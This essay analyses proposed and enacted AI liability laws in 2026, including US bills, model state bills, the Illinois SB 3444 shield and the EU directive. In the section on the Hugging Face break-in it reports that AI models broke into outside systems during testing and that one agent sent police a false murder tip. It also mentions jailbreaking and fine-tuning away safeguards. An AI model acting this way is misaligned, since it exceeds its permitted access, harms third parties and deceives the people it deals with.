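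A developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification", meaning a deployer's change that altered the product's purpose or use and that the developer had not authorized or reasonably anticipated. This exception would probably not protect the developer of an open-weight model when someone trains it to stop refusing harmful requests, because developers know that people do this.

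Startups could fairly object that the AI LEAD Act is too broad. It has no threshold for cost, computing power or revenue, whereas SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The act also defines AI to include software that makes predictions with a statistical model, so it could cover a two-person company's spam filter.

The bill's list of harms includes "distortion of a person's behavior that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person". Reason, a libertarian magazine, cited that language and noted that free speech protections for AI companies are still legally ambiguous. The sponsors included a finding by Congress that the bill doesn't implicate expressive speech, but that wouldn't stop a defendant from making the free speech argument that Character.AI made in Garcia.

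One AI company, Bria AI, is among the bill's endorsers. Its chief AI strategy officer, Vered Horesh, said the bill's greatest value was in setting clear standards for responsible development, more than in punishing companies afterward. The other endorsers are mostly children's safety groups, campaigners and trial lawyers, and none is a large frontier developer.

The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee as S. 2937, *To establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* (2025). It has not become law. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

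### The Future of Life Institute's two model bills

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI. In July 2026 it published two model bills, which are templates that a state legislator could introduce. One would extend product liability to frontier models, and the other would impose strict liability for catastrophes.

The product liability bill in Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would classify a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. This would settle the question that OpenAI is contesting in the San Francisco suicide cases. Courts would then apply the state's existing tests for defects and consider further factors, including whether the model's safeguards against misuse were "reasonably robust" against jailbreaking and removal by fine-tuning. They would also consider the quality of the developer's testing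 and whether people could realistically intervene in time to stop the model.

Under these factors, the hospital could use the attacker's misuse as evidence about the product. It would ask how easily the attacker got past the model's refusals, and the developer would have to show that its safeguards were reasonable for a model that could hack. Developers would have to keep their test results and logs for six years. If they couldn't produce them, a court could assume that the missing records would have hurt their case. That would help a plaintiff who has no other way to learn what the developer knew.

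Under the bill, a developer could avoid being treated as the manufacturer by proving that someone else's substantial alteration of the model had caused the harm. The alteration would have to be one that the developer could not reasonably have foreseen. The bill expressly excludes routine fine-tuning and any change that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable". An open-weight developer would therefore usually remain responsible when someone removed the model's safeguards. The bill would also apply to harm from models released before it took effect, including open-weight models that their developers can no longer recall.

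The strict liability bill goes much further. Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, argues that frontier developers should face the same rule as other people who carry on extremely dangerous activities. The bill itself, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would apply if a frontier model caused any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths;
- serious injury or illness in at least 500 people;
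- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion in property damage within 12 months.

The bill adds up the harm done by all of a developer's models over a year, so 100 deaths in separate events could qualify if plaintiffs proved that the models had caused them. The infrastructure category has no minimum amount of damage. The hospital's six-day closure fell far short of a critical harm under SB 1047, but the hospital's lawyers could argue that it was a significant disruption of infrastructure vital to public health under this bill.

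Under the bill, if the harm was large enough, victims wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless or that the model was defective. Only frontier developers would have to pay. Deployers, cloud companies, universities and ordinary users would be exempt, although victims could still sue them under other laws. If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them. The bill would also void contracts in which a deployer promised to cover the developer's losses, so the indemnity clauses described earlier wouldn't protect developers in a catastrophe.

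The bill makes no exception for misuse. If a terrorist used a frontier model to kill 100 people, the developer would owe damages even if its safeguards were the best in the industry. The developer could still dispute whether the model had caused the deaths, for example by showing that the terrorist had learned nothing important from it.

A developer that released a model's weights would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from the model or models derived from it. The time limit would give open-weight developers some relief, though five years is a long time to be liable for how strangers use a model.

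### The break-in at Hugging Face

The later 2026 bills came after OpenAI disclosed in July that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The developers' standard argument, that the misuser is to blame, couldn't apply because there was no misuser. OpenAI had built the models and was running them itself.

In early August, lawyers at Ballard Spahr noted that Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during security tests (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026, *AI Gone Rogue*). By the end of September, AI companies had disclosed break-ins at government websites. In October, Anthropic revealed that one of its agents had tried to fill out visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder (Kahn, 2026, *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*). The White House then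 ordered frontier developers to disclose such incidents immediately. Each disclosure makes it harder for a company to argue that it could not have foreseen the next break-in.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the first bill after the break-in. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or restrict a dangerous model, but it does not address compensation. Developers could face penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

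The earlier liability bills would have done little for Hugging Face. To win a design case under the AI LEAD Act, a victim must show what was wrong with a product when the developer sold or distributed it, but these models were still being tested. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill covers development as well as release, but Hugging Face's losses were far too small to count as a catastrophe. Hugging Face could sue for negligence without a new statute.

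Criminal law is a worse fit because the main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, was written for human hackers and generally requires proof of intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators that this could limit its use against companies whose AI agents break into systems. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, likewise found that existing law may offer no clear answer.

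### Bills about AI agents

Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the incident and called the company's conduct "reckless", according to the IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. He then held a Senate hearing on September 30, where he argued that if a company recklessly makes AI agents that shut down a bank or a hospital emergency room, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible" (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)).

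Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, proposed amending the 1986 hacking law. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes separate tests for operators and developers. A person or company operating an agent would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage through hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. State attorneys general and the federal government could bring civil suits and criminal charges against both. In an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, Murphy promised to make developers prioritize safety "or face prison time".

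The bill covers deliberate misuse as well as agents that act on their own. If someone used an agent to attack a hospital, that person would be the operator, and the developer could be liable as well. Frontier developers test their models for hacking ability and publish the results, so they could hardly deny knowing about that ability. Their defense would depend on whether their safeguards were reasonable.

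Accounts of the bill differ on how careless a developer would have to be. Roll Call describes liability for "reckless design", which usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. 葉 describes a test closer to negligence, which covers a developer that merely should have known of the risk. Ordinary carelessness is rarely enough for a prison sentence, so developers would have good reason to ask for the recklessness standard in the criminal part of the bill.

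Reports differ on whether the senators had introduced the bill by early October. Roll Call reported that Hawley planned to introduce it, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that the senators already had. The bill has not become law.

Two other drafts focus on harm to outsiders. One is the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released as a discussion draft on October 7, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by their agents. Under such a rule, Hugging Face could sue OpenAI even though it was not a customer. The "misconduct" in the title is the AI's, so the draft seems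 aimed more at agents that misbehave than at people who misuse them.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, has a similar clause. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, Transformer reported in December 2026 in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The clause would not clearly cover a terrorist attack planned with a model's help, since the terrorist would have intended the attack. A developer could therefore support the clause and still maintain that people who misuse models should be liable for the misuse.

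### Drafts that would create a duty of care

In September 2026, Republican senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair, were negotiating a bill with Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the government could also block a model's release, and that the company could challenge the decision in court.

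How much the bill's "duty of care" would help victims depends on who could enforce it. If victims could sue over a breach, the bill would remove a major uncertainty in negligence law, because a judge could no longer rule that developers owe no duty. If only the government could enforce it, victims would gain little. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September, so it was unclear who could enforce the duty or how the bill would treat misuse. The draft would also override state AI laws, which could take away claims that victims have now, depending on the wording.

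An earlier Senate draft, the Trump America AI Act of March 2026, would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes it as a move toward product liability. Similar bills in Illinois, New York and other states would treat AI as a product, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*

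### Is frontier AI abnormally dangerous?

Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, thinks advanced AI belongs in the same legal category as blasting with dynamite, an abnormally dangerous activity already subject to strict liability. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, bases the argument on AI companies' own statements that models are rapidly getting better at hacking and that no safeguard is perfect. If they are right, some risk to computer systems remains however careful a developer is. Strict liability would make the developer pay for that risk instead of leaving it to strangers. Juries would also not need to study the latest research to decide what reasonable care required.

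The Hugging Face break-in, which Porcaro calls a "perfect example", doesn't support the argument very well. By Porcaro's account, OpenAI tested an advanced model with few safeguards and took nearly a week to realize that it was responsible. A negligence suit could succeed on that evidence of carelessness. A better example would be a break-in by a model whose developer had taken every sensible precaution. Supporters could reply that outsiders rarely know what precautions a developer took. The Hugging Face case is unusual because so much about it became public.

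Another difficulty, which Porcaro acknowledges, is that courts have traditionally reserved the label "abnormally dangerous" for activities that threaten physical injury or property damage, while many AI incidents involve stolen data or lost money. A hospital closure that kills a patient would fit more easily. Courts seldom add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, so a state legislature is more likely to make the change. The Future of Life Institute's bill would do so by declaring frontier AI development abnormally dangerous.

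The case for extending this kind of liability to misuse is less obvious, though there is at least one precedent. In Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund (1978), thieves had blown up a store of explosives in Alaska to hide their theft, damaging buildings nearby. The state's supreme court held the explosives' owners strictly liable, reasoning that theft and deliberate detonation were among the dangers that made storing explosives so hazardous. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers is in a roughly similar position when a criminal misuses it. But stored explosives do nothing useful for the public until someone takes them out, whereas a hosted model answers millions of legitimate requests a day. Strict liability would push the developer to refuse some of those requests too.

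Kahn reported in Fortune in October 2026 that strict liability was gaining support but had serious drawbacks. It might not work, could curtail open-weight development, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets.

The effect on open-weight models depends on the odds of a catastrophe. Suppose a developer expects its model to have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $2 billion in damage in each of the five years after release. Its expected liability is $2 million a year, or $10 million in total. A very large company might accept that cost to attract programmers to its technology. If the chance is one in a hundred, the total rises to $100 million, and few companies would pay that to release a free model. A developer that sells access to its model could recover the money by raising prices, but people who download free weights pay nothing. Nobody knows the true odds, and a cautious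 company would probably assume the worse figure.

Supporters of strict liability would answer that if a release has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 billion in damage, the developer should think hard about whether to go ahead. But strict liability would also discourage safe releases if developers couldn't tell them apart from dangerous ones.

Kahn's less familiar point is that a developer that has to pay when a software firm's coding assistant goes wrong has a reason to enter that firm's market and build the assistant itself, because it can then control how the model is used. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would strengthen that incentive, since it exempts the software firm and forbids the developer to recover its losses from the firm by contract. The developer could also charge its customers more, supervise them closely or refuse to supply them. The institute's product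 liability bill would cause less of this problem, because a careless deployer would share the cost.

### The European Union's two directives

The EU has already extended strict product liability to software, after considering a second law that would have made it easier to sue for negligence over AI.

The European Commission proposed that second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim proved that a company had breached certain duties, courts could also have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. The victim would still have had to show fault. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

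The EU's revised Product Liability Directive remains in force, and member states must apply it to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Manufacturers must pay for harm caused by defective products, including software and AI systems, even without proof of carelessness. If a case is too technically complex for a victim to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court may presume either point once the victim shows it is likely.

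Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim also isn't reduced when a third party's act contributed to the damage, such as a hacker exploiting a weakness in the product. Once the victim has established that the product was defective, the manufacturer can't avoid liability just by blaming the misuser. But a court could decide that a criminal's use of a general-purpose coding model doesn't by itself make the model defective.

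Only individuals can claim under the directive, which covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), and damage to private property or data. In a European version of the earlier example, the patient's family could sue, but the hospital couldn't recover its lost income. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so an open-weight model from a volunteer project could be exempt, while one that a company releases as part of its business might not be.

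### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who pays | For what harm | Standard | If someone else misused or altered the model | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers of any AI system, sometimes deployers | Physical, financial, reputational or mental | Negligence, broken promises, or strict liability for defects | Liable for foreseeable misuse of a defective product; no strict liability for harm solely from an unforeseeable alteration | Not law; sent to a Senate committee in 2025 |
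| Product liability model bill | Frontier developers, distributors and deployers | Harm covered by state product law | State tests for defects, plus new factors | Developer must prove that an unforeseeable alteration caused the harm | Template for states |
| Strict liability model bill | Frontier developers only | Catastrophic | Strict | No exception for misuse; five-year limit for open-weight releases | Template for states |
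| Senate duty-of-care draft | Developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic | Duty to design against the risk | Unsettled | Not law; no text by mid-September |
| Hawley and Murphy bill | Developers and operators of agents | Hacking | No reasonable safeguards (developers); knowledge of the risk (operators) | Both can be liable | Not law |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm to third parties from agents | Makes suits easier | Mainly about agents' own actions | Discussion draft |
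| SAFE AI Act | Developers | Harm to third parties | Liability for unintended actions | Deliberate misuse not obviously included | Discussion draft |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software makers | Death, injury, private property and data | Strict liability for defects | A third party's contribution doesn't reduce liability | Applies to products marketed after December 9 |

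### What companies have said

OpenAI came closest to answering one of the 2026 bills. Hawley had invited Sam Altman to the September hearing, and Altman declined. A spokesperson told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived only the Friday before, and that the company looked forward to working with Hawley and others on federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". The statement didn't mention liability, so it gives no evidence of whether OpenAI opposes the bill.

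The day before the hearing, AI executives signed a commitment to safety values at the White House. It states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and calls for layers of controls and audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it does not require companies to support giving victims a new right to sue.

Some developers have taken positions on open-weight models that bear indirectly on liability. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and dozens of other companies urged policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that the models strengthen defenses and increase transparency. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought open models were more likely to do the opposite, according to 葉. A company could oppose a ban while accepting liability for careless releases, but a strict liability rule harsh enough to end open release would raise many of the same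 objections.

Anthropic's 2024 letters on SB 1047 come closest to a developer's position on liability for catastrophic misuse. Anthropic wanted developers to share liability if an inadequate safety plan had contributed to a catastrophe. That is much closer to negligence than to the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill, which would make a developer liable even if its plan was excellent. Anthropic could consistently support liability for inadequate plans and oppose strict liability.

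The objections in the trade groups' 2024 letters apply better to the strict liability bill than to SB 1047. CalChamber's phrase "regardless of culpability" was wrong about SB 1047 but would accurately describe the institute's bill.

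## When have developers asked for protection from lawsuits by law?

In 2026, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill to protect developers from lawsuits over some of the worst harms their models could cause. Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI was asking for more than the trade groups that fought SB 1047, which mostly wanted California to leave the law as it was, so victims would have kept any claims they already had. A liability shield takes existing claims away, and it needs a stronger justification because it frees a company from a duty that other businesses still have.

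### The harms that SB 3444 covered

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on February 4, 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, the bill's formal title, a developer that met certain conditions would "not be held liable for critical harms". A critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model also had to have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways:

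- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by acting with no meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

The weapons clause covered deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist using a model to make a pathogen. The other clause covered models that act on their own, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face, and cause far more harm than that break-in did. Because that clause involved no misuser, the argument that the misuser is responsible could justify only part of the protection from lawsuits.

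Unlike SB 1047, the bill did not cover cyberattacks directed by a person. The hospital in the earlier example could still have sued the developer for negligence, because a human attacker directed the model and the damage was far below the thresholds.

SB 3444's thresholds also had the odd effect of protecting developers from lawsuits over larger harms but not smaller ones. If a developer's carelessness helped a terrorist seriously injure 99 people with a chemical weapon, all of them could sue for negligence, but if the attack seriously injured 100, none could. SB 1047 had used a high threshold for the opposite purpose, to identify the harms for which developers should take more responsibility.

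### What a developer had to do

The liability shield did not cover a developer that caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness is much harder to prove than carelessness, because a plaintiff needs evidence that people at the company knew of the danger and ignored it.

The developer also had to publish a safety and security protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. The protocol had to summarize how the developer tested for critical harms, what results would cause it to act, what safeguards it used, and how it protected unreleased weights from theft. A developer that ran the model itself also had to describe in the protocol how it would monitor for critical harm. The transparency report had to summarize the test results and the steps the developer took in response. The developer could redact trade secrets from both documents.

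These conditions were weak. The bill set no minimum standard for the tests or safeguards, so a developer could qualify with a poor plan. It required the developer to follow the plan only "prior to the release", so on a literal reading, a company that promised to monitor its model after release and then carelessly failed to would have kept its protection. The bill also required neither document if the developer didn't reasonably foresee a material difference in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

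A developer that had already written a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the safety requirements adopted under the European Union's AI Act, or by signing an agreement that let a US federal agency test its models. Government testing would have been a more useful condition than a published summary, but the bill didn't make the legal protection depend on the results.

Developers could also comply with the Illinois bill by complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework. California's SB 53 already required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, without protecting them from liability. A developer that obeyed SB 53 might therefore have gained protection in Illinois without taking any new precautions.

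### What victims would have lost

Suppose a hosted model has a filter that blocks detailed questions about making pathogens. An engineer carelessly switches it off during an update, and nobody notices for two weeks. In that time, a terrorist uses the model's answers to infect 150 people, who all become seriously ill. The developer had published its protocol and report, and had followed the protocol before release.

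Under existing law, the victims could sue the developer for negligence. They would have to show that the developer owed them a duty and that the filter would have stopped the attack, but carelessness would be enough to establish fault. Under SB 3444, they would have lost that claim unless they could show that someone at the company had known about the broken filter and ignored the danger. They would also have lost any product liability claim, because the bill made no exception for defective products.

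Victims could still have sued the terrorist, who would almost certainly be unable to pay. The bill created no compensation fund and didn't require developers to carry insurance. If victims had an average of $2 million each in medical costs and lost income, for a total of $300 million, they would have borne most of that loss themselves.

### OpenAI and Anthropic on opposite sides

OpenAI's stated reasons for backing the bill had little to do with this loss. It said the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). It also pointed to its work with lawmakers in California and New York on safety frameworks, and said it hoped state laws would inform a national one.

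Those are reasons to make developers publish their safety plans, but not to make people injured by a developer's carelessness give up their claims. OpenAI's supporters could defend the shield as a trade in which developers explain their precautions in public and in return avoid lawsuits large enough to bankrupt them. That trade would have been more attractive in 2024, when no state required such disclosures, than in February 2026, when SB 53 already required them.

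PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* described OpenAI's support for the bill as a notable shift, because the company had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills until then. OpenAI's 2024 letter against SB 1047, for example, asked for federal rules and did not mention protection from lawsuits.

Anthropic announced in April that it opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state and local government relations in the US, said that good transparency legislation should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That exaggerates the protection the bill offered, because victims could still have sued over reckless or intentional conduct, and over any harm too small to count as critical. But for the catastrophes it did cover, the bill would have removed the claims victims were most likely to be able to prove.

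Two law professors also criticized the bill to Munis. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, called its approach "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior of Drexel University said that companies are typically liable for harm from highly dangerous activities even if they weren't at fault, so requiring proof of recklessness set "the bar very low" for developers. No US court has held that building frontier models is such an activity, as blasting is, though Lior's comparison assumes it. But the bill was also lenient compared with ordinary negligence law, which applies even to businesses that do nothing unusually dangerous.

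Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would have made frontier developers and large chatbot providers write, publish and follow a plan for public safety and child protection. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), the attorney general would also have set up a way for companies and the public to report safety incidents. According to Munis, the bill would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. OpenAI supported removing an existing liability in the same session. But the part of SB 3261 about catastrophes dealt with plans and reports, so Anthropic's support for the bill doesn't show that the company wanted more liability when a terrorist misused its models.

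Illinois legislators approved a frontier AI law that spring, but it came from neither bill. The Senate sent both SB 3261 and SB 3444 to its committee on AI and social media on February 18. SB 3444 then missed a series of committee deadlines, and the Senate returned it to the Assignments Committee on May 22. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records no vote on it.

Legislators instead passed SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks, report serious incidents, and hire outside auditors from 2028. The law contains no private right of action, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, so victims can't sue a company for violating it. But that doesn't by itself shield developers from negligence lawsuits.

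### Other proposed shields

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, proposed a narrower federal shield in June 2025. Her RISE Act would have protected developers when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used an AI tool to serve a client and the client was harmed. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish technical documents explaining how its model worked, how well it performed and where it was likely to fail. The shield wouldn't have covered recklessness or fraud.

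For example, if a radiologist relied on a model that missed a tumor, the patient could have sued the radiologist under the act but usually not the developer. Like the misuser argument, this puts responsibility on the person who decided how to use the model. But radiologists have training, a license and usually insurance, so they are much better able than a criminal to prevent the harm or pay for it. The act wouldn't have affected the hospital's claim, because the man who attacked its network was not a professional serving a client. Congress did not pass the act in 2025.

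In 2025, California state senator Jerry McNerney proposed SB 813 with the support of the nonprofit Fathom. Under the bill, the state would have approved independent private organizations to set safety standards and certify the developers that met them. The 2025 drafts gave certified developers an advantage in court if someone sued them over an injury or property damage.

SB 813 would have required more of developers than SB 3444, because an outside certifier would have judged their precautions. But it could have affected ordinary injury cases as well as catastrophes, and developers could have looked for the most lenient certifier. How much the bill weakened victims' claims would have depended on what certification proved in court. If it was only evidence of reasonable care, the hospital could still have presented evidence that the developer was careless, but if it was a complete defense,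 the hospital would have lost even if the certifier had missed an obvious flaw. The California legislature did not pass SB 813 in 2025.

The Trump administration came closest to adopting the misuser argument. In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a federal AI law. These reportedly included barring states from penalizing developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models.

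The effect of that rule would depend on what "penalize" means. If it means only fines and other state punishments, victims could still sue for damages. If it includes damages, the hospital would lose its negligence claim under state law, even if the developer had ignored repeated warnings about the attacker's account. On that reading, the recommendation would protect developers more broadly than SB 3444 did, because it would apply to any amount of harm and wouldn't require a safety plan. It would not help a developer whose model broke into a network on its own. Only Congress could turn the recommendation into law.

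### Pre-emption in the companies' own proposals

Federal law can also remove some of a company's liability by displacing state law, which is called pre-emption, because most injury claims depend on state law. Riegel v. Medtronic (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst during a patient's heart procedure. A federal statute barred states from adding "requirements" for medical devices that the government had approved. The Supreme Court held that these requirements included the duties enforced by negligence and product liability suits, so the patient lost those claims. A federal AI law with similar wording could block such claims without mentioning liability. Congress can prevent that by stating in the law that injury claims are still allowed.

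Less than two months after Anthropic criticized the Illinois bill, OpenAI published a plan for federal legislation, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The company wrote that developers should still have to answer for severe harms, and that the law should not give them "blanket safe harbors". The word "blanket" leaves room for a shield with conditions, like the one in SB 3444, even though the line sounds like a retreat from that bill. Khan (2026), in a critique with the same title, calls the line "a stance rather than a standard" and points out that OpenAI hadn't specified how careless a company must be to be liable, who could sue, or whether following the federal rules would protect a company in court.

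In the same plan, OpenAI asks Congress to pre-empt state laws "that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks". OpenAI appears to mean statutes such as SB 53 and gives no sign of wanting to end negligence suits. But judges would apply the words Congress wrote, and a developer sued over a biological attack would have a strong incentive to argue that negligence law regulates the same risk.

Liability would also matter more under OpenAI's plan than under a licensing system. The government would have to test the most capable models before release but could not block their release, and a developer could release its model if the government missed its deadline. The threat of damages would be one of the few things discouraging a developer from releasing a model that had tested badly. In July, Lehane (2026) wrote for OpenAI in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*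 that federal testing should shift the emphasis toward prevention, "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward". A company can hold that view without asking for protection from liability, though a legislator who accepted it might see less need for lawsuits.

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would also pre-empt some state AI laws. It would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own.

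Critics of the draft focused on the government's power to stop a release, not on victims' right to sue. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Within days Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) listed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded outside evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace of development. The list includes neither a liability shield nor shared liability for catastrophes, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal in 2024.

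### Did the labs ask for a liability exemption in September 2026?

On September 15, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that the government should not "give these labs a liability exemption", which he said was "what they are asking for". FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026) quotes him saying that the labs wanted to slow down together but were also asking, "please give us a waiver on liability".

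Bessent spoke three days after Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for a slowdown. Amodei (2026) proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress. He warned that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Wright (2026), in *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*, quotes his request for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which Amodei wrote was needed "for antitrust reasons".

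Antitrust law stops rivals from working together to avoid competition. If two airlines agree to fly fewer planes so they can charge more, courts will usually condemn the agreement without asking whether it had a good purpose. Lawfare has explained that a pact among AI companies to delay their next models could look similar, because it would be a detailed agreement among direct competitors about when to release products. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) worried that fear of antitrust cases could deter companies from cooperating on safety even when the public would benefit.

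An antitrust waiver would protect Anthropic from a claim that it had conspired with Google to delay a model, but the hospital could still sue Anthropic for carelessly helping a hacker. Bessent used "liability" to mean responsibility for the harm that models do, since he went on to say that he wanted developers to be "liable for what they build and generate". His charge was therefore wrong about Amodei's request.

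One possible explanation for the mistake is that lawyers also speak of "antitrust liability", and companies had been asking for relief from that. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. That was a bigger request than the one in Amodei's essay, but it still had nothing to do with injured people. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that the company didn't currently need an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety.

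Bessent may also have been thinking of Illinois, where five months earlier OpenAI had backed SB 3444, a bill to shield developers from claims for mass deaths. His charge would have been fair if aimed at OpenAI's support for that bill, but it was unfair to "these labs" as a group because Anthropic had publicly opposed the bill.

According to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026), Bessent repeated the charge on CNBC on September 21, saying that the labs were warning of a 10% chance of destroying the world while asking the government for "a liability shield". His position also conflicts with the White House recommendation from March if that recommendation covers damages, because the administration had then itself proposed to free developers from liability for other people's crimes.

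The request that Amodei did make drew better objections. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, said the companies seemed to be calling for a "cartel". The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of such waivers. Rivals who meet to discuss safety could also agree to keep prices high or new competitors out.

A waiver could also affect injury suits indirectly. If every major developer agreed on the same weak safeguard, victims would find it harder to show that any one of them had been careless, because no competitor would have done better. A court could still find a developer careless, however. In the T.J. Hooper case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, although most tugs didn't have them, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

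### What other industries gave in return

Congress has shielded dangerous or essential industries from lawsuits before, but in two of the best-known cases it also made sure victims had a source of compensation.

Private companies in the 1950s were unwilling to build nuclear plants if one accident could bankrupt them. Congress limited their liability in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and has renewed the law several times. Each plant must now carry $500 million in private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, although Congress has promised to consider further compensation.

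After a serious enough accident, the operator must also give up many of its usual defenses. Victims don't have to prove that the operator was careless, and it can't escape liability by arguing that a third person's unforeseeable act caused the accident. Nuclear operators got a limit on how much they would pay in return for giving up their own version of the misuser argument. The limit may be too low, since the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan cost well over $100 billion, but victims would still share a large fund.

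Vaccine makers received their protection in 1986, after lawsuits had driven several companies out of the market and doctors feared shortages. Congress set up a compensation program funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease it protects against. People who believe that a covered vaccine injured them must apply to the program before they can sue the manufacturer. They have to show that the vaccine caused the injury, or that the program presumes it did, but they don't have to prove fault. The program has paid out more than $5 billion. It limits compensation for a death to $250,000, and someone who rejects its decision can sue only on narrower grounds than before.

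Neither arrangement would transfer easily to AI. An investigator can usually tell which reactor leaked, and doctors know a lot about which injuries vaccines cause. It might be much harder to show that a particular model had helped a terrorist, especially if the terrorist had used several. But only a few companies build frontier models, and Illinois could have required each to carry insurance or contribute to a fund after a catastrophe.

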